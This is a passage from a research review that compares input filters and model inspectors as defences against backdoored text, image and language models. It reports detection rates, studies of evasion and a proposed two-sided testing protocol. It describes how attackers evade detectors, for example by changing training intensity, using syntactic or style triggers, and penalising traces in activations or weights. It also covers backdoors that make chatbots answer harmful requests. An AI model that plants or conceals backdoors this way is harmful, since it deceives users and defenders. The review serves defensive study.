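| Hate speech, sentence | 90 / 55 / 33 | 45 / 35 / 13 | 100 / 95 / 0 |
| Hate speech, syntactic | 80 / 15 / 7 | 45 / 35 / 47 | 100 / 90 / 0 |
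| Film reviews, word | 90 / 50 / 66 | 5 / 0 / 93 | 5 / 40 / 33 |
| Film reviews, sentence | 65 / 30 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 85 / 33 |
| Film reviews, syntactic | 25 / 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 45 / 95 / 33 |

Weaker and stronger training each lowered the detection rate in 12 of the 18 settings, though not the same 12. An attacker who picked the better of the two for each setting would have lowered the rate in 15. In two of the other three, PICCOLO's detection rate was already zero.

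On hate speech, the weight classifier ranks first under default training but last when the attacker chooses the training intensity. Averaged over the three triggers, detection rates under default training are 100% for the weight classifier, 90% for DBS and 62% for PICCOLO. If the attacker chooses the best of the three intensities for each trigger, the averages fall to 0%, 43% and 33%, respectively.

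Inspectors have no general advantage over filters against the syntactic trigger. On hate speech, the share of backdoored models that DBS caught fell from 80% to 15% or 7%. On film reviews it caught just 25% even under default training, although its developers' test on the same dataset implies that it caught at least 90%. Thresholds may explain part of the gap. The attack may also explain part of it, since *Hidden Killer* poisoned a far larger share of the data and reached an ASR of 98%, compared with 75% here. With less poisoned data, phrases such as "when you" are probably a weaker signal to the model, so the search has less to find.

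Other models gave broadly similar results. For a sentence trigger in hate speech, PICCOLO's detection rate on Electra-base fell from 100% to 22% under weaker training and 20% under stronger training. On RoBERTa-large, the weight classifier's rate fell from 100% to 89% under weaker training and 0% under stronger training. The one test on a generative model used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and a word trigger in film reviews. There, the weight classifier's rate fell from 77% to 17% under weaker training and 7% under stronger training.

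Changing the training doesn't always help the attacker. Stronger training raised PICCOLO's detection rate for word triggers in film reviews from 5% to 93%, and weaker training raised the weight classifier's detection rate for the syntactic trigger from 45% to 95%. An attacker would want to test a model against the likely detector before releasing it, which is easy when the detector is public.

The default and weaker results move in steps of five percentage points, as they would with 20 models each, so the rise from 25% to 30% for DBS may reflect a single model. Yan and colleagues also report no false-alarm rates for these two datasets. This makes high scores hard to interpret, because a detector that flagged every model would score 100%, but it doesn't affect the falls to zero.

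### Two ways to miss a trigger

The loss forms a landscape in which each point is a candidate trigger and the height is that trigger's loss. After default training, the true trigger lies at the bottom of a deep valley with sloping sides. The search follows the slope down to it, and the low loss there reveals the backdoor.

Weaker training leaves gradients that lead towards the trigger but raises the loss at the trigger itself. The search may therefore reach the true trigger and still reject it because the loss is above the threshold. The defender could raise the threshold, but that would flag more clean models, and DBS already flagged 17% of clean models in the TrojAI test.

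Stronger training has the opposite effect. The model fits the exact trigger so closely that similar text no longer activates the backdoor. The loss is then nearly flat except very close to the trigger, so the gradient gives the search little indication of where the trigger is. This hindered DBS most on sentence and syntactic triggers, but it could still find a single rare word easily.

Yan and colleagues plotted this landscape for the sentence trigger and reported a loss at the true trigger of about 0.6 after default training and 5.0 after weaker training. The 5.0 can hardly be a per-input average like the one in the formula above, because a two-class model's loss is at most 0.69 whenever it chooses the target label, and the weakly trained models chose it for at least 74% of triggered inputs. The plot may use a different scale, but it still supports the explanation that weaker training leaves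 a higher loss.

The weight classifier fails for a different reason. Stronger training moves the weights much further from their starting point, so the layer statistics fall outside the range of the 100 models used to train the classifier. Its decision trees learned to separate clean models from backdoored models with default training, and they can misclassify a model that is far from both. Weaker training changes the statistics less, which is consistent with its smaller effect on this detector.

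A defender could add strongly trained models to the 100 examples, as Yan and colleagues suggest, but the retrained classifier would need its own adaptive test. The tests so far used the same two recipes, one weaker and one stronger, for all three detectors. Neither recipe was tuned to a particular detector, so the worst-case results may be lower than the table shows.

Most of this attack is open only to a supply-chain attacker, since a poison-only attacker can change only the amount of poison.

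Yan and colleagues suggest that where a defender can monitor the deployed model, defences that catch the backdoor when it is triggered could be more reliable. Adding such a monitor is sensible, but the study didn't test one against models trained to evade it, so the results can't show that monitors are more reliable than the three detectors.

### ToxScreen and the problem of jailbreaks

A defender using trigger inversion on a classifier can try every label, but a chatbot can produce almost any text, so the defender needs some idea of what bad behaviour to look for. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model and doesn't know the trigger or whether a backdoor exists. Its benchmark contains about 800 backdoored language models built from six public ones,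 with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, adopt a negative tone, label harmful prompts as safe or criticise a particular person. Some are triggered by a single token or a fixed phrase, others by any mention of a concept, a prompt written in Gen Z slang or a prompt about the targeted person.

Gradient-guided searches never recovered a planted trigger. One widely used method repeatedly swaps tokens in a short string to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to a request. The strings it found worked, but they were jailbreaks, which get past a model's refusals without a planted backdoor. Trigger inversion relies on clean models having no short text that produces a low loss. Chatbots often have such text, so a low loss is much weaker evidence of a backdoor in a chatbot than in a film-review classifier.

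Hughes and colleagues got better results by simply testing every string on a list. They added each string to about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by ASR. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a trigger that made the model answer harmful requests ranked first, with an ASR of 97%.

Some of the first-place rankings mean little, since in one safety classifier 97% of random tokens also changed the label. In another model, so many ordinary tokens worked as jailbreaks that the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious, which could be enough to reject it even if nobody finds the trigger.

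The test also gave the look-up a large advantage. The list contained the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, and the test inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender knows neither the trigger nor its position. For a single-token trigger, the defender could make up for this by testing the whole vocabulary in several positions, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. For phrases, the search soon becomes impractical. Testing the list took about 3.6 million model responses, while testing all ordered pairs of 24,000 tokens would take about 86 billion. The look-up results therefore show that a ranking can often pick out the right string once it is on the list, but they provide much less evidence about whether a defender would have put it there.

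A paraphrase or style trigger can't be on the list. The look-up tests x ⊕ c, the prompt x with the same string c added each time. A style trigger replaces x with a rewritten version, T(x), whose words depend on the content of x. Adding a fixed string can't rewrite every prompt in Gen Z style or every film review as scripture. A slang word might partly activate such a backdoor, as "when you" did for the syntactic trigger, but an attacker can reduce that risk by spreading the style over many common words. In an online summary of the work, Hughes and colleagues say they expect the look-up to fail on triggers that aren't made of particular tokens.

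Triggers based on a concept are a partial exception. One backdoor trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an attack success rate of up to 97%. A defender could have found it by trying the names of well-known politicians, even without trying Biden's.

To separate backdoors from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how much each candidate weakens the link between the model's refusals and the weights that produce them. Planted triggers tended to weaken it more than jailbreaks did. Ranking candidates by this measure recovered 42% of triggers, while the gradient searches recovered none. The method still needs a list of candidates, so, like the look-up, it misses triggers based on style.

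### Backdoors trained to leave fewer traces

Hughes and colleagues also trained concealed backdoors by penalising the model whenever its activations or outputs on ordinary prompts moved away from those of the original model. Backdoors that turned the tone negative kept an average ASR of about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model. Backdoors that made models answer harmful requests mostly failed, with an average ASR of about 9%, compared with 39% for similar backdoors trained without the penalty. In the 8-billion-parameter model, concealment destroyed the backdoor and roughly halved scores on general tests.

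Like the Harry Potter experiment in the previous section, this suggests that concealing a backdoor often lowers its ASR. However, the reported results cover only whether the backdoors worked, not how often the look-up or any other detector missed them, so the backdoors that kept a high ASR could still be easy to find.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) measured detection for a defender who also has the original model. They compared a 4-billion-parameter language model with backdoored versions of it and translated the differences into lists of words. The best method, which used differences in the weights, placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales when triggered.

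Petrowitsch and colleagues then tried to hide the backdoors. Penalising traces of the behaviour on ordinary prompts defeated the methods that compare activations or outputs, but barely affected the best weight-based method. Rearranging the weights without changing what the model computes had the reverse effect, as did training only certain layers. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion. If they had tested only one kind, the methods it barely affected would have looked robust.

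Their scores are also not detection rates, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A real defender would have to notice "whale" in a long list and find it suspicious.

### A theoretical limit

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient detector can find, even with a better search or more varied examples.

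The first result concerns a defender who can only query the model. The attack uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary model, which then gives the attacker's output if the input contains a valid signature and behaves normally otherwise. Finding a triggered input by querying the model would amount to forging a signature. The construction works for any model, but someone who can read the weights might notice the added check.

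The second result holds even when the defender has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain methods that learn from random features, where part of the model is fixed at random values and only the rest is trained. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random choices. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one.

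BERT and the chatbots in ToxScreen don't learn in this way, so the second result doesn't prove that their backdoors are undetectable. It does rule out a weight inspector that works on every possible model. Both constructions also need an attacker who builds the model or controls its randomness, and a poison-only attacker does neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

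The theorems concern what a defender can learn from the model, so citing them in favor of input filters would be one-sided without a similar analysis of what filters can do. A filter might have an advantage against the signature construction, because a signature is valid only for a particular message. A filter that rewrote every input would probably invalidate the signature, even if it detected nothing.

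## What happens when each attack meets the other side's defences

A syntactic trigger gets past ONION, and poison with overlapping activations gets past SPECTRE. An attacker who faces a filter and an inspector together needs one backdoor that gets past both. Building one could be much harder if hiding it from one defence exposes it to the other.

### Why two separate worst cases are not enough

Suppose a defender runs both defences and raises the alarm when either one does. For an attack a, let F(a) and I(a) be the detection rates of the filter and the inspector. The pair's detection rate, C(a), then lies between two limits:

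max(F(a), I(a)) ≤ C(a) ≤ F(a) + I(a)

The share of backdoors caught by at least one defence is near its lower limit if both defences catch the same backdoors, and near its upper limit (which can't exceed 100%) if they catch different ones. The figures below are invented.

| Attack (invented figures) | Filter | Inspector | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, designed against the filter | 30% | 90% | 90% to 100% |
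| B, designed against the inspector | 95% | 20% | 95% to 100% |
| C, designed against both | 40% | 35% | 40% to 75% |

Testing each defence separately against adaptive attacks would give worst detection rates of 30% and 20% whether or not attack C is possible. However, the pair catches at least 90% of backdoors if attack C is impossible, and may catch only 40% if it is possible. Separate tests can therefore show which defence is better on its own, but not how much a defender gains by running both. Two detectors will also usually raise more false alarms than one.

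### Twelve image attacks against pruning and fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues collected 12 published attacks on image classifiers and 17 defences, but didn't test every pairing. Their fullest results cover nine defences that alter the finished model. Four of them prune it, removing or switching off neurons that seem to carry a backdoor. CLP, for example, estimates how strongly each channel (a group of neurons that responds to one pattern anywhere in the image) could amplify a change in its input, then prunes the outliers. The other five fine-tune the model, mostly on a small set of clean images. FT-SAM, for instance, reduces unusually large weights as it trains.

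These defences belong on the inspector's side because they work on the model, but they try to remove a backdoor rather than detect one. They can be run on any suspect model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor, and they are scored on the remaining ASR and any loss of clean accuracy. A detector may easily find a backdoor that survives pruning, and an hour of fine-tuning may remove one that no detector finds.

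The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 5% for the attacks that poison data.

| Attack (images, CIFAR-10) | Attacker controls | ASR without a defence | Average ASR, four pruning defences | Average ASR, five fine-tuning defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Some data | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Blend | Some data | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% |
| Adap-Blend | Some data | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% |
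| Narcissus | Some data | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |
| WaNet | Training | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| BppAttack | Training | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| DFST | Training | 100% | 28.4% | 9.2% |
| DFBA | Weights | 100% | 5.0% | 54.6% |
| Grond | Training | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% |

WaNet's warping is too slight for people to notice, yet pruning removed its backdoor far more thoroughly than that of BadNets, whose patch anyone can see. BppAttack, which makes small changes to an image's colours, did little better than WaNet. Xu and colleagues suggest that a trigger that barely changes the picture needs a stronger response inside the model to have any effect. They measured that response for each channel k as

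TAC_k = E‖f_k(x) − f_k(T(x))‖

where f_k is the channel's output, T(x) is the image x with the trigger added, and E is the average over clean images. In most of the backdoored models, a few channels had much higher values than the rest. For all ten attacks they checked, pruning those channels removed the backdoor while clean accuracy stayed high. A real defender can't calculate TAC without knowing the trigger.

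Results varied widely around the averages in the table. Adap-Blend, the Adaptive-Blend attack designed to make activations overlap, had an ASR of 99.6% after CLP but 1.6% after RNP, another pruning method. RNP also cut clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%. FT-SAM on its own reduced all 12 published attacks to an ASR of 24% or less, so the averages would matter little to a defender who had chosen it.

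WaNet wasn't designed to hide its backdoor in the weights, so its result against pruning is a static one. It doesn't show that making a trigger hard to see in the image exposes the backdoor in the weights. AdvDoor, whose trigger is also imperceptible, kept an average attack success rate (ASR) of 44.6% after pruning, more than BadNets did.

A more direct test added a training step to existing attacks to make the backdoor less conspicuous in the weights. Against the pruning method ANP, this step raised the attack success rate (ASR) considerably for BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend, but only a little for WaNet and BppAttack. For many triggers, an attacker can therefore add concealment in the weights to any concealment the attack already has. The very faint triggers of WaNet and BppAttack may conflict with concealment in the weights, although a different training step might work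 better for them.

Xu and colleagues also tested Adap-Blend against an input filter, Scale-up, which brightens an image and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. Scale-up's ROC-AUC was 0.76 against Adap-Blend, the same as against BadNets and lower than the 0.87 against ordinary Blend. Making the activations overlap did not make the trigger easier for this filter to detect, though nobody had adapted the attack to Scale-up.

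### Grond and the attacker it assumes

Xu and colleagues designed their attack, Grond, to be hard to detect in the images, the activations and the weights. It uses a faint trigger that resembles features of the target class, leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct and spreads the backdoor over many neurons. The spreading step uses nearly the same sensitivity measure that CLP uses to prune, so Grond is adaptive against CLP, while most rival attacks are static.

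The comparison also includes attackers with different levels of access. Grond needs control of training, whereas BadNets, Blend, Adap-Blend and Narcissus only poison data, so Grond's lead over them partly reflects its greater access. Its lead is much larger over the other attacks in the table that require similar access, meaning control of training or the ability to edit the weights. The best of these averaged 28.4% after pruning.

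Xu and colleagues also tried to achieve the same concealment by poisoning the training data alone. Their most successful version had an ASR of 90.8% without a defence and 5.8% after CLP. However, they reported only one approach, in an appendix, and Narcissus, which also only poisons data, kept an average ASR of 84.5% after pruning. An attacker limited to poisoning may therefore still succeed.

Grond's results also depend on the model. After FT-SAM, Grond's ASR was 80.1% in the ResNet-18 but 16.9% in a DenseNet-121, when the trigger came from a model of the same design. In four large vision transformers, its ASR stayed at or above 85% against the three fine-tuning defences tested.

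Xu and colleagues ran five trigger-inversion methods on 20 Grond models at three poisoning rates, and no method ever flagged more than five of the 20. But they ran these methods only on Grond, so we can't tell from the results whether it is harder to detect than other attacks. They also don't report false-alarm rates for clean models.

IBD-PSC, a model inspector that judges run-time inputs, had a ROC-AUC of almost 1 for BadNets and 0.87 for Adap-Blend. For Grond it was 0.57 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 0.06 at 1%. A ROC-AUC of 0.06 means that triggered images nearly always looked less suspicious than clean ones, so a defender who also flagged unusually low scores might have caught most of them. This would probably not have worked against the version with 5% poison.

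Another defence, CT, looks for poisoned training images by training a model in a way that disrupts ordinary learning but leaves a backdoor intact. At the 5% poisoning rate used in the table, it found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images. At 1%, it found 208 of 500 and wrongly flagged 6,690 clean images. CT needs the training set, which the victim of a supply-chain attack usually doesn't have.

### Footprints in the picture, the activations and the weights

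In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces, or "footprints", that ten image attacks leave in the image, the activations and the weights. They compared images with and without the trigger. They then measured how far triggered and clean examples separate in the activations, partly with the silhouette score. In the weights, they looked for channels that respond strongly to the trigger or have an unusually large influence on later layers.

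The comparison uses 76 backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on four datasets. The table gives each attack's average footprint percentile among models trained on the same dataset, from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest).

| Attack (images) | Picture | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
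| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the image, Adap-Patch in the activations and Grond in the weights. No attack or family of attacks has a small footprint in all three. Grond comes closest, but its footprint in the image is only the fifth smallest of the ten.

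Abad and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that Grond is stealthy in all three spaces, citing Xu and colleagues. The three papers share several researchers, so the later finding is a revision by an overlapping group rather than an independent rebuttal. Xu and colleagues judge stealth by whether people can see the trigger and whether defences stop the attack, while Tajalli and colleagues rank attacks against one another. In that ranking, BadNets's visible patch counts as a smaller change to the picture than Grond's invisible pattern, because several measures favour a trigger that changes only a few pixels. It's fair to call Grond hard to see and unusually well hidden in the weights, but "stealthy in all spaces" is too strong.

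Tajalli and colleagues calculated rank correlations across the 76 models to see how far the measures agree. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The intervals account for similarities among models with the same attack.

| Measures compared (images) | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within the picture | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
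| Within the activations | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Within the weights | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Picture and activations | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Picture and weights | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Activations and weights | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

The fourth and fifth correlations are only slightly negative, and their intervals include zero. They would be clearly negative if hiding a backdoor in the picture generally exposed it inside the model. Tajalli and colleagues describe a trade-off, and one pair of measures shows a strong one, but overall the figures better support the weaker claim that we can infer little about a backdoor's footprint inside the model from a small footprint in the picture. Footprints in the activations and weights tend to grow and shrink together, so an inspector that examines activations and one that examines weights may miss some of the same backdoors.

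The correlations also describe only attacks that people have already built, mostly to hide in one place. They can't show how well a determined attacker could hide in all three. Grond was designed to do that, and its footprints are the most balanced of the ten attacks.

A footprint is not a detection rate. Only one of the footprint measures can be calculated from the weights alone. The rest need clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned examples, and an input filter never sees the clean version of a triggered picture. Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on two of the datasets and found that a footprint was most closely associated with a defence's results when the defence examined the same place that the footprint measured. No single measure predicted the results of all ten.

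### When a failed backdoor looks hidden

At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Adap-Patch had an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on CIFAR-100. Its silhouette scores were almost the same, at 0.05 and 0.06, compared with 0.36 and 0.46 for BadNets. The low score on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence that the attack hides well, because the model never properly learned the backdoor and so was unlikely to treat triggered images differently.

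The backdoor in the CIFAR-100 model hardly works, so a detector tested on that model would seem to miss it. An evasion result should therefore count only if the backdoor reaches a minimum attack success rate (ASR). Only two of the eight Adap-Patch models reached 60%, and one of those reached 80%. Grond had five models above 60% but only one above 80%.

Tajalli and colleagues checked whether those few successful models were flukes by training each attack 14 more times on CIFAR-10. Thirteen of the 15 Adap-Patch models reached an ASR of 80%, and all had silhouette scores of 0.20 or lower, while the lowest score among 28 models with other attacks was 0.37. Grond again left little trace in the weights on two of the three measures. Both attacks can hide a working backdoor on CIFAR-10, but there is much less evidence that they can on the other datasets.

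Across all 76 models, a small footprint in the picture barely reduced the attack success rate, since BppAttack and DFBA could leave one and still succeed close to 100% of the time. The smallest footprints in the activations and weights came with lower success rates.

### Text triggers against activation detectors

Experiments on text compare filters and inspectors more directly. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION and several activation detectors against the same kinds of trigger in film reviews, using models from BERT up to language models with 3 billion parameters. The detectors read a model's activations as each input arrives. NAS counts neurons whose activations fall outside their normal range. MS, which *DUP* introduces, measures how far an input's activations lie from those of clean text and how they change from layer to layer. Both wrongly flag roughly 4% to 9% of clean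 reviews.

| Trigger (text, film reviews) | Model | ASR with ONION | Triggered inputs NAS missed | Triggered inputs MS missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | BERT | 38.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Syntactic | BERT | 90.7% | 91.7% | 44.0% |
| Biblical style | BERT | 83.6% | 60.2% | 32.1% |
| Rare word | Llama 3.2, 3B | 23.3% | 82.6% | 32.1% |
| Syntactic | Llama 3.2, 3B | 98.7% | 78.2% | 24.1% |
| Biblical style | Llama 3.2, 3B | 99.9% | 9.3% | 0% |

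In BERT, the triggers that defeat ONION are also harder for both detectors to catch than a rare word. In the Llama model, however, the style trigger was much easier to detect than the rare word, and NAS also caught nearly all style-triggered inputs in BART and Qwen. NAS missed at least 78% of inputs with the syntactic trigger in every model.

The results for the style attack may overstate how well the detectors find backdoors. Both detectors compare an input with ordinary film reviews, and a review rewritten as scripture is unusual whether or not the model has a backdoor. Hu and colleagues do not report how the detectors score such text in a clean model, so their results don't show whether the detectors respond to the backdoor or to the style. The same doubt applies to ONION's results in the table because, as Shen and colleagues found, clean models often give text in this style the attacker's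 label too.

This table is a one-sided basis for ranking ONION below MS, because nobody had designed the syntactic and style triggers to avoid activation detectors.

Hu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which trains the model to keep the activations of poisoned examples close to those of clean ones. They report only how well *DUP* then removed the backdoor from BERT by retraining the model to unlearn its responses to the inputs that MS flags. The ASR after removal rose from 5.5% to 8.4% for the syntactic trigger and from 5.8% to 12.3% for the style trigger. These increases are small, but without the ASR before removal or the detection rates, they don't show whether the adaptive attack hid the backdoor from MS. Removal can work even when detection is poor. MS missed 44% of the inputs with the ordinary syntactic trigger, but unlearning the ones it caught still cut ASR to 5.5%.

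### Text triggers against pruning

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* tests six ways of pruning attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to each other. It uses BERT and film reviews, and measures the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the model labels positive.

| Defence (text, BERT) | Error rate, syntactic trigger | Error rate, style trigger |
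|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with larger updates | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Best pruning method for each trigger | 31.7% | 28.1% |

The best pruning methods lowered the error rate by 10 points for the syntactic trigger and by 7 for the style trigger. Fine-tuning with larger updates did almost as well without pruning. The differences between the last two rows are smaller than the variation between runs.

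The paper doesn't give the backdoored model's error rate before fine-tuning, so the total reduction is unknown. It also doesn't give an error rate for a clean model. If that rate were close to the 25.5% that Shen and colleagues measured for the syntactic trigger, most of the remaining 31.7% would be ordinary mistakes, but the two experiments differ too much to subtract one figure from the other.

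### Pairings that remain untested

*Hidden Killer*, *DUP* and the work of Yan and colleagues on training intensity test the syntactic trigger against both sides, but not in the same version. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) also includes both ONION and activation clustering, in models of program code. For ordinary text, the three studies leave these gaps:

| Version of the syntactic trigger (text) | ONION | Activation detectors | Weight classifier and trigger inversion |
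|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Trained more weakly or strongly | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |
| Trained to keep activations close to clean ones | Not tested | Removal only | Not tested |

Two of the gaps in the ONION column matter less than they seem, because ONION scores a sentence with its own reference model and deletes the same words however the attacker trained the suspect model. A supply-chain attacker can change the training to evade an inspector without making the trigger any easier for ONION to find. The attacker may still lose some ASR, which only a test would show. We can't assume the same of filters that query the suspect model, such as RAP or token substitution, because different training could change the outputs they rely on.

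The gaps in the evidence are more serious on the inspector's side. No result shows how many inputs an activation detector misses when a syntactic backdoor has been trained to evade it, or whether that training also affects a weight classifier. These studies also don't test the Adap-Blend approach in text, where a poison-only attacker would keep the correct labels on some sentences that have a syntactic trigger.

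For images, neither Xu and colleagues nor Tajalli and colleagues tested a classifier trained on the weights of clean and backdoored models. Grond would be a natural test for one because it has the smallest footprint in the weights of any attack they measured. Xu and colleagues also didn't run Scale-up on WaNet or BppAttack, the two attacks in their set that most clearly prioritise concealment in the image.

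## A protocol that tests both sides equally

None of the studies described so far attacked a filter and an inspector equally hard, so their results can't show which is the better defence. A test that attacked both equally hard could, and most of the rules it needs already exist in guidance on testing one defence at a time. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues wrote such guidance for adversarial examples, and Abad and colleagues included a short list of guidelines for backdoor defences in their survey.

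This guidance includes little about rival defences. Carlini and colleagues tell anyone comparing a new defence with an old one to use the old one's accuracy under the strongest published attack. If later work cut a claimed 99% to 80%, the comparison should use 80%. This doesn't help when nobody has attacked the old defence.

The table lists the steps of a matched test, the published guidance behind each one and what a two-sided comparison has to add.

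| Step | Published guidance | Added for a two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix what the attacker controls and knows | Carlini and colleagues; Athalye and colleagues | The same attacker faces both defences |
| 2. Tune the defences, set the false-alarm rate and freeze them | Abad and colleagues on equal tuning; Athalye and colleagues on freezing | One false-alarm rate, in one unit |
| 3. Set a minimum ASR and clean accuracy | Abad and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues supply the reasons | Fixed minimums for every attack |
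| 4. Give the attackers equal effort | Carlini and colleagues on plotting results against effort | Equal budgets for each side |
| 5. Run every attack against every defence | A precedent from adversarial examples | A joint attack and a combined defence |
| 6. Let the defenders revise once, then attack again | Athalye and colleagues on attacking every new version | One revision for each side |
| 7. Publish every result | Carlini and colleagues on code and models; Abad and colleagues on repeated runs | All twelve cells |

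The running example is a company that downloads a finished text classifier for film reviews. The company can screen the reviews, inspect the model, or do both. All figures for this company are invented.

### Fixing the attacker

Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker by its goals, capabilities and knowledge. Here, a supply-chain attacker wants the classifier to label negative reviews as positive when they contain a trigger.

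The attacker also knows how both defences work, because defenders can't count on keeping a method secret. Carlini and colleagues allow small secrets, such as a random choice made afresh for each input, if the defender can easily replace the secret and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A matched test has to apply the same rules to both defences. If the attacker gets the filter's reference language model and threshold, the attacker should also get the inspector's trained weight classifier and its threshold. Otherwise, the test itself favours the inspector.

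Both defences must also face the same kind of attacker, and the defender must be able to run both. Abad and colleagues say that their own experiments do not follow a single threat model, because each defence makes different assumptions about access. That is reasonable for a survey, but it makes the results less useful for judging which defence is better. In the running example, the company cannot use activation clustering because it has no training set. A comparison that includes activation clustering would need a poison-only attacker and a separate table of results.

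### Putting two kinds of error on one scale

A 5% false-alarm rate means different things for a filter, which classifies inputs, and an inspector, which classifies models. One solution is to measure what the user and the attacker lose under each defence. The false-alarm rate is then the share of correct answers to ordinary inputs that the user loses because of the defence. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of reviews, the user loses about 5% of those answers. If an inspector wrongly rejects 5% of clean models, the user loses every correct answer those models would have given, which is also about 5% across the whole collection.

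The detection rate is the share of working triggered inputs that the defence stops. An inspector that rejects a backdoored model stops all of that model's triggered inputs. ONION deletes words and never raises an alarm, so an attack counts as stopped when the deletions keep the model from giving the attacker's output. A false alarm is a clean review that the model gets wrong because of the deletions.

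Without a shared false-alarm rate, a defence can appear better than another even though it has made the classifier useless. Abad and colleagues tested two defences, AIBD and BadExpert, on CIFAR-100 images. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, AIBD had an average attack success rate of 0.0% and an average clean accuracy of 3.5%, compared with 66.8% and 81.0% for BadExpert. AIBD left clean accuracy at 3.6% even without an attack, so it had mostly stopped the classifier from working.

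Each defence's developers get the same time and the same practice models for tuning before they set the threshold. Abad and colleagues recommend either default settings for every defence or the same tuning effort for each. They used defaults themselves and concede that this probably underestimated several defences.

Setting the inspector's threshold requires many clean models. Five false alarms in 100 clean models are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the company would want several hundred. These models should differ from the backdoored ones only in the poison, because otherwise an inspector might score well by detecting some ordinary difference in training. For every configuration in ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues trained a matching clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

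The developers then freeze everything, including the thresholds. This rules out using one threshold for the syntactic attack and a different one for another attack, as DBS did.

### Which attacks count

The Adap-Patch results on CIFAR-100 already showed why every attack needs a minimum ASR. Abad and colleagues make the same point about two weak attacks on handwritten-digit classifiers.

Damage to the model also matters. In an online summary of their work, Hughes and colleagues argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model keeps its capabilities and normal behaviour, since nobody would deploy it otherwise. Some of their own backdoored language models might not have met that condition, because their accuracy on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed from that of the matching clean model by up to 10 points.

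The company might therefore require an ASR at least 70 points above a clean model's, and accuracy on clean inputs within two points of that model's. The syntactic trigger on film reviews would meet the ASR requirement, with a difference of 72.7 points in BERT, but the biblical style would not, with a difference of 14.7.

Any minimum attack success rate (ASR) is somewhat arbitrary, so the tester should choose it before seeing results and repeat the analysis with a lower one. An attacker who can try several times may be satisfied with a backdoor that works on 40% of inputs. The tester should also publish attacks that fall short as failures, because repeated failure to hide a working backdoor from a defence counts in that defence's favour. In ToxScreen, for example, the best concealed backdoor for harmful requests had an ASR of only 28%.

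### Equal effort, and results at every level of effort

Three teams now design attacks, one against the filter, one against the inspector and one against both. Each gets the same computing time, working hours and number of scored attempts. An attempt is a finished attack that the team submits for scoring against the frozen defence. Practice on a private copy uses up computing time and hours but not attempts. These limits stop the filter team from gaining a large advantage just because it can check a sentence in a fraction of a second.

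A single result at the end of the budget can mislead, so the tester should also record the lowest detection rate found so far at several earlier points. The figures below are for attacks that meet the minimums.

| Computing time per team (invented figures) | Filter, lowest detection rate | Inspector, lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | 58% | 81% |
| 50 hours | 41% | 66% |
| 100 hours | 36% | 44% |
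| 200 hours | 35% | 25% |

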